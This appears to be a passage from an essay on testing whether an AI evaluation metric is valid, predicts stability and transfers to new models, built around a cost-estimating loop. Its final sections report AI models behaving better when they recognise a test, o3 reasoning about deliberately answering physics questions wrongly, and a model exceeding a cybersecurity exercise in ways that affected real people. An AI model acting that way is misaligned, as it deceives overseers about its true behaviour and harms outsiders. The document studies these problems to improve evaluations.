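The company can calculate w by comparing each suggestion with the model's response. If the checker suggests lowering the estimate by 5 points and the model lowers it by 4, w is 0.8 in that round. The company averages w over half of the projects and uses that average to predict the recovery in the other half. It should split the data by project, because rounds within one run depend on each other, and putting them in both halves would make the prediction look better than it is.

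With a gain of 0.5 and a w of 0.8, the predicted errors after the push are

10, 10, 6, 2, −0.4, −1.2, −1.0, −0.6.

Nothing happens in the first round because the checker is still responding to the earlier, correct estimate. If w were 0.4, the error would still be 3.2 at the sixth entry, so this test can distinguish the two values.

The company should also try pushes of different sizes in both directions. According to the equation, a 30% push should produce errors three times as large as a 10% push does at every round. If the model ignores large suggestions, the equation describes only small errors. Some runs should have no push, to show how much the estimates vary without one.

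### Pushing the loop until it fails

Predicting when the loop will become unstable is a harder test than describing a smooth recovery, which many wrong equations can do. When w is 0.8, the loop should become unstable once the gain *a* exceeds 1/0.8, or 1.25. At the usual gain of 0.5, *a*·w is 0.4, so the loop should remain stable with a delay of three rounds, where the limit on *a*·w is 0.445, but not with a delay of four, where the limit is 0.347.

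The company can raise the gain on a test copy and compare the swings with the predictions.

| Gain set by the harness | Predicted change in the size of the swings over 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Shrink to 0.01% |
| 1.0 | Shrink to 11% |
| 1.2 | Shrink to 66% |
| 1.3 | Grow to 148% |
| 1.5 | Grow to 619% |

Near the ceiling the swings change slowly, so the company needs long runs or many repeats to tell a gain of 1.2 from one of 1.3. It also needs a definition of failure that includes swings that level off. For example, it could count a run as a failure if the swings are at least as large in the last 20 rounds as in the 20 before.

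The gain at which the loop fails can also help locate a mistake. If it fails at about 0.77, the corrections are probably arriving two rounds late instead of one. If it remains stable well above 1.25, the model may have started to discount the suggestions because they overshoot. Then w depends on the gain, so a value measured at a gain of 0.5 can't predict the ceiling.

### Forecasting a model that nobody has tested

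The company has tested the equation only on models it already has. To find out whether the metric transfers, it has to forecast the most capable models without using their data. Suppose w rose by 0.1 with each of the first four models. The company extends this trend to the next two and compares the forecast with a baseline that assumes no change from the fourth model.

| Model | Measured w | Highest stable gain | Forecast from the trend | Forecast of no change |
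|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.67 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.43 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | – | – |
| 5 (held out) | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 6 (held out) | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The trend fits the first four models perfectly, but the baseline is closer on both of the other two. A developer who reported only the fit to past models would have missed this.

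However, the baseline's forecast is too high, so a company that set the gain to 1.22 would destabilise both new models. The trend's forecasts are too low, which is safer. Suppose a forecast fails if the true ceiling is below it or more than 10% above it. Then the trend passes for model 5 and fails for model 6, and the baseline fails for both. A company that chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore make either method win.

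The team testing the metric should register the forecast, the criterion and the reasons for excluding any run before it gets access to the new models, ideally with an outside body that can confirm the date. It must also avoid adjusting the harness for the held-out models before the test, because those models would then be part of the fitting data.

### A registered prediction that failed

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues registered predictions of this kind about emotional support. One was that advice restraint would jump at a particular step up in size within a model family. Advice restraint means holding back advice when a user mainly wants someone to listen. A language model scored the conversations.

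They measured the jump with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller model, minus the chance that it is lower. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.50 means the larger model scores higher in 75% of comparisons. The prediction required a delta of at least 0.55, or at least 0.50 under a weaker fallback criterion.

| Model family | Step up in size | Observed delta |
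|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mini to standard | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 to 27 billion parameters | 0.210 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku to Sonnet | 0.403 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite to Flash | 0.111 |

The jump failed to appear in all four families. A delta of 0.403 is a sizeable improvement, but it misses the criterion. Without one, the researchers could have counted it as a success. Six of their ten registered hypotheses failed and two succeeded.

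The registration was internal, so outsiders can't confirm when it happened. The description of the hypothesis also lists only the GPT and Qwen steps, although the results cover four. The prediction failed whether one counts only the listed steps or all four.

After seeing the data, Huang and colleagues found jumps in another trait, how models match the user's emotional tone, and labelled this result exploratory. They report a delta of at least 0.5 in every family, but one passage lists 0.371 for GPT-5.4 and 0.049 for Claude. To find out whether these jumps are real, someone would have to predict them in new models.

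The same study shows how a "no change" baseline can fail. Across 26 transitions between successive model generations, restraint fell by more than one point on a ten-point scale only once, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. A forecast that it would never fall that far would have been right 25 times. In that one transition, restraint fell by 2.44 points while the average of all nine traits fell by only 0.32, so a company that tracked the average would probably have missed the drop. Adding an instruction to listen rather than advise raised restraint by more than it had fallen, so a changed prompt could also have hidden the drop.

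### How many trials a rare failure needs

A stable loop can still make correct estimates wrong. Suppose the company wants to show that one revision does this to fewer than 0.5% of the correct estimates, the boundary that Liu and Meng reported.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no corruption in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 5%. The upper limit is therefore about

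3/n.

To get it down to 0.5%, the company needs about 600 initially correct estimates, none of them corrupted. If the model's first estimate is right 75% of the time, that takes 800 projects. One corrupted estimate raises the requirement to about 950 initially correct estimates, and two raise it to about 1,260.

A good model can easily fail this test. A model with a true corruption rate of 0.2%, well under the limit, has only a 30% chance of completing 600 trials without a corruption. The company would do better to plan a larger test that permits a few corruptions.

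Measuring the correction rate is harder still for a strong model. If the model is right 97% of the time, 600 correct estimates come with only about 19 wrong ones, too few to measure how often it fixes its errors. The company could choose harder projects, but that would change the mix of tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that a metric transfers between models. Each new model is only one trial of that claim, however many times the company runs it. If ten successors in a row matched their forecasts, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a mismatch would still be 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n.) Even this calculation assumes that the models are independent draws from one population, and successive models from one developer are not.

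Many researchers don't report such limits. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When one right answer isn't enough

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, which has 136 groups of four similar questions, shows how much this matters. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a group's four questions four times.

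The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers in a group had to be right, they passed an average of 86% of the groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on this stricter test.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of the groups would have passed. More passed than that because errors cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question.

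If the company tested 60 projects ten times each, it would have 600 results but perhaps far fewer independent trials. If corruption depended entirely on the project, the upper limit would be 3/60, or 5%, instead of 0.5%. The company should use 600 different projects and vary the wording of the documents.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower. Requiring every answer to be right is also too strict for a loop that can recover from a mistake, though it suits a step that nobody can undo, such as sending the estimate to a customer.

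### What the number measures

A metric can predict well without measuring the property it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as extraversion, which they can measure only indirectly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies it to language models.

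Researchers often try to infer a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores. Kearns found that the standard statistical method, which psychologists use for human abilities, tends to extract a factor that mostly tracks model size. Another method, based on scaling laws, ignores measurement error and fits the chosen benchmarks too closely. Kearns combined the two methods in a model where size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. This model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law method.

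The company's w might have the same problem. It is supposed to measure how readily a model accepts corrections, but it rises with every new model in the table. It could partly reflect arithmetic skill, since a model that miscalculates the new estimate also misses the suggested value. To separate the two, the company could give the models the same arithmetic without a correction, or compare models of similar size that received different training.

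It could also estimate w both from the recovery after a push and from the gain at which the loop fails. If both estimates are about 0.8, w probably describes a real property of the loop. If general ability scores predict the failure point as well as w does, w adds nothing to the forecast.

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish internal validity, whether a score reflects the ability under test, from external validity, whether that ability carries over to real use. A w measured on finished projects may have internal validity but lack external validity, because live projects have missing documents and changing prices, and nobody yet knows their true cost.

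### Limiting a claim to a range

If a metric has passed its tests on some models, the company can make a claim limited to the conditions it tested. For example, it might say that the loop is stable for any model with a w between 0.5 and 1, given this harness, a one-round delay and a gain of 0.5. It would then have to check w for every new model.

Some safety claims about frontier models depend on the models' limited capabilities in a less obvious way. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because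 the models had limited capabilities, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if the safeguards work exactly as before.

A claim like this is useful only if someone can tell when a model leaves the range. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

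A model may therefore cross a boundary before anyone notices. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

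*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the kind of evidence according to the level of uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, a safety argument can use direct measurements of the system. When it is high, the argument may have to rest on the system's structure and on theory, which also need supporting evidence. In the cost-estimating loop, the company can measure w for its current model. Before the next model is released, it has only the record of its earlier forecasts. For a model far beyond any it has tested, it might rely only on features of the harness, such as a hard-coded cap on how far an estimate can move per round.

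Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. One problem they considered was that the agent might become more capable during the period a safety claim covers. The trial showed that people could write such arguments, but not that the arguments lead to better decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

So far we have assumed that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That would be false if, for example, a model corrupted 2% of correct estimates in ordinary use but none when it recognised a test.

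| Share of test cases the model recognises | Corruption rate in tests | Corruption rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% |

If successive models recognised more of the tests, the company's test results would improve steadily even if the models behaved no better in ordinary use. The model in the last row has a 30% chance of passing the test with 600 correct estimates, although its corruption rate in ordinary use is four times the limit. More trials would only give the company a more precise figure for the corruption rate in tests, which is lower than the rate in ordinary use.

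In a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being in a test. Only better training would give a developer good reason to expect the same improvement in ordinary use.

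A model may also perform worse on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some incorrectly. In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its score there would match that of a model that never considered underperforming, so a tester could tell the two apart only by reading their written reasoning. This check will become less useful if models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down.

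The company can test for recognition directly by presenting the same projects in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as round numbers and invented company names, and one that looks like ordinary work. If w is 0.8 in the first version and 0.6 in the second, the metric depends on those signs. If w is the same in both, the model may still have recognised both as tests from signs the company overlooked.

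The disturbance itself can suggest to the model that it is being tested. A sudden 10% jump in the model's own estimate looks artificial, and Llama-3.3-70B sometimes restarted its answer when researchers inserted off-topic text. A wrong quote among the project documents would be less noticeable, but the company would have less control over the size of the resulting error.

After release, the company can also keep calculating w from real use, because its logs contain both the suggestions and the model's responses. This would reveal any difference in w between tests and real use, but only after customers had started to rely on the estimates.
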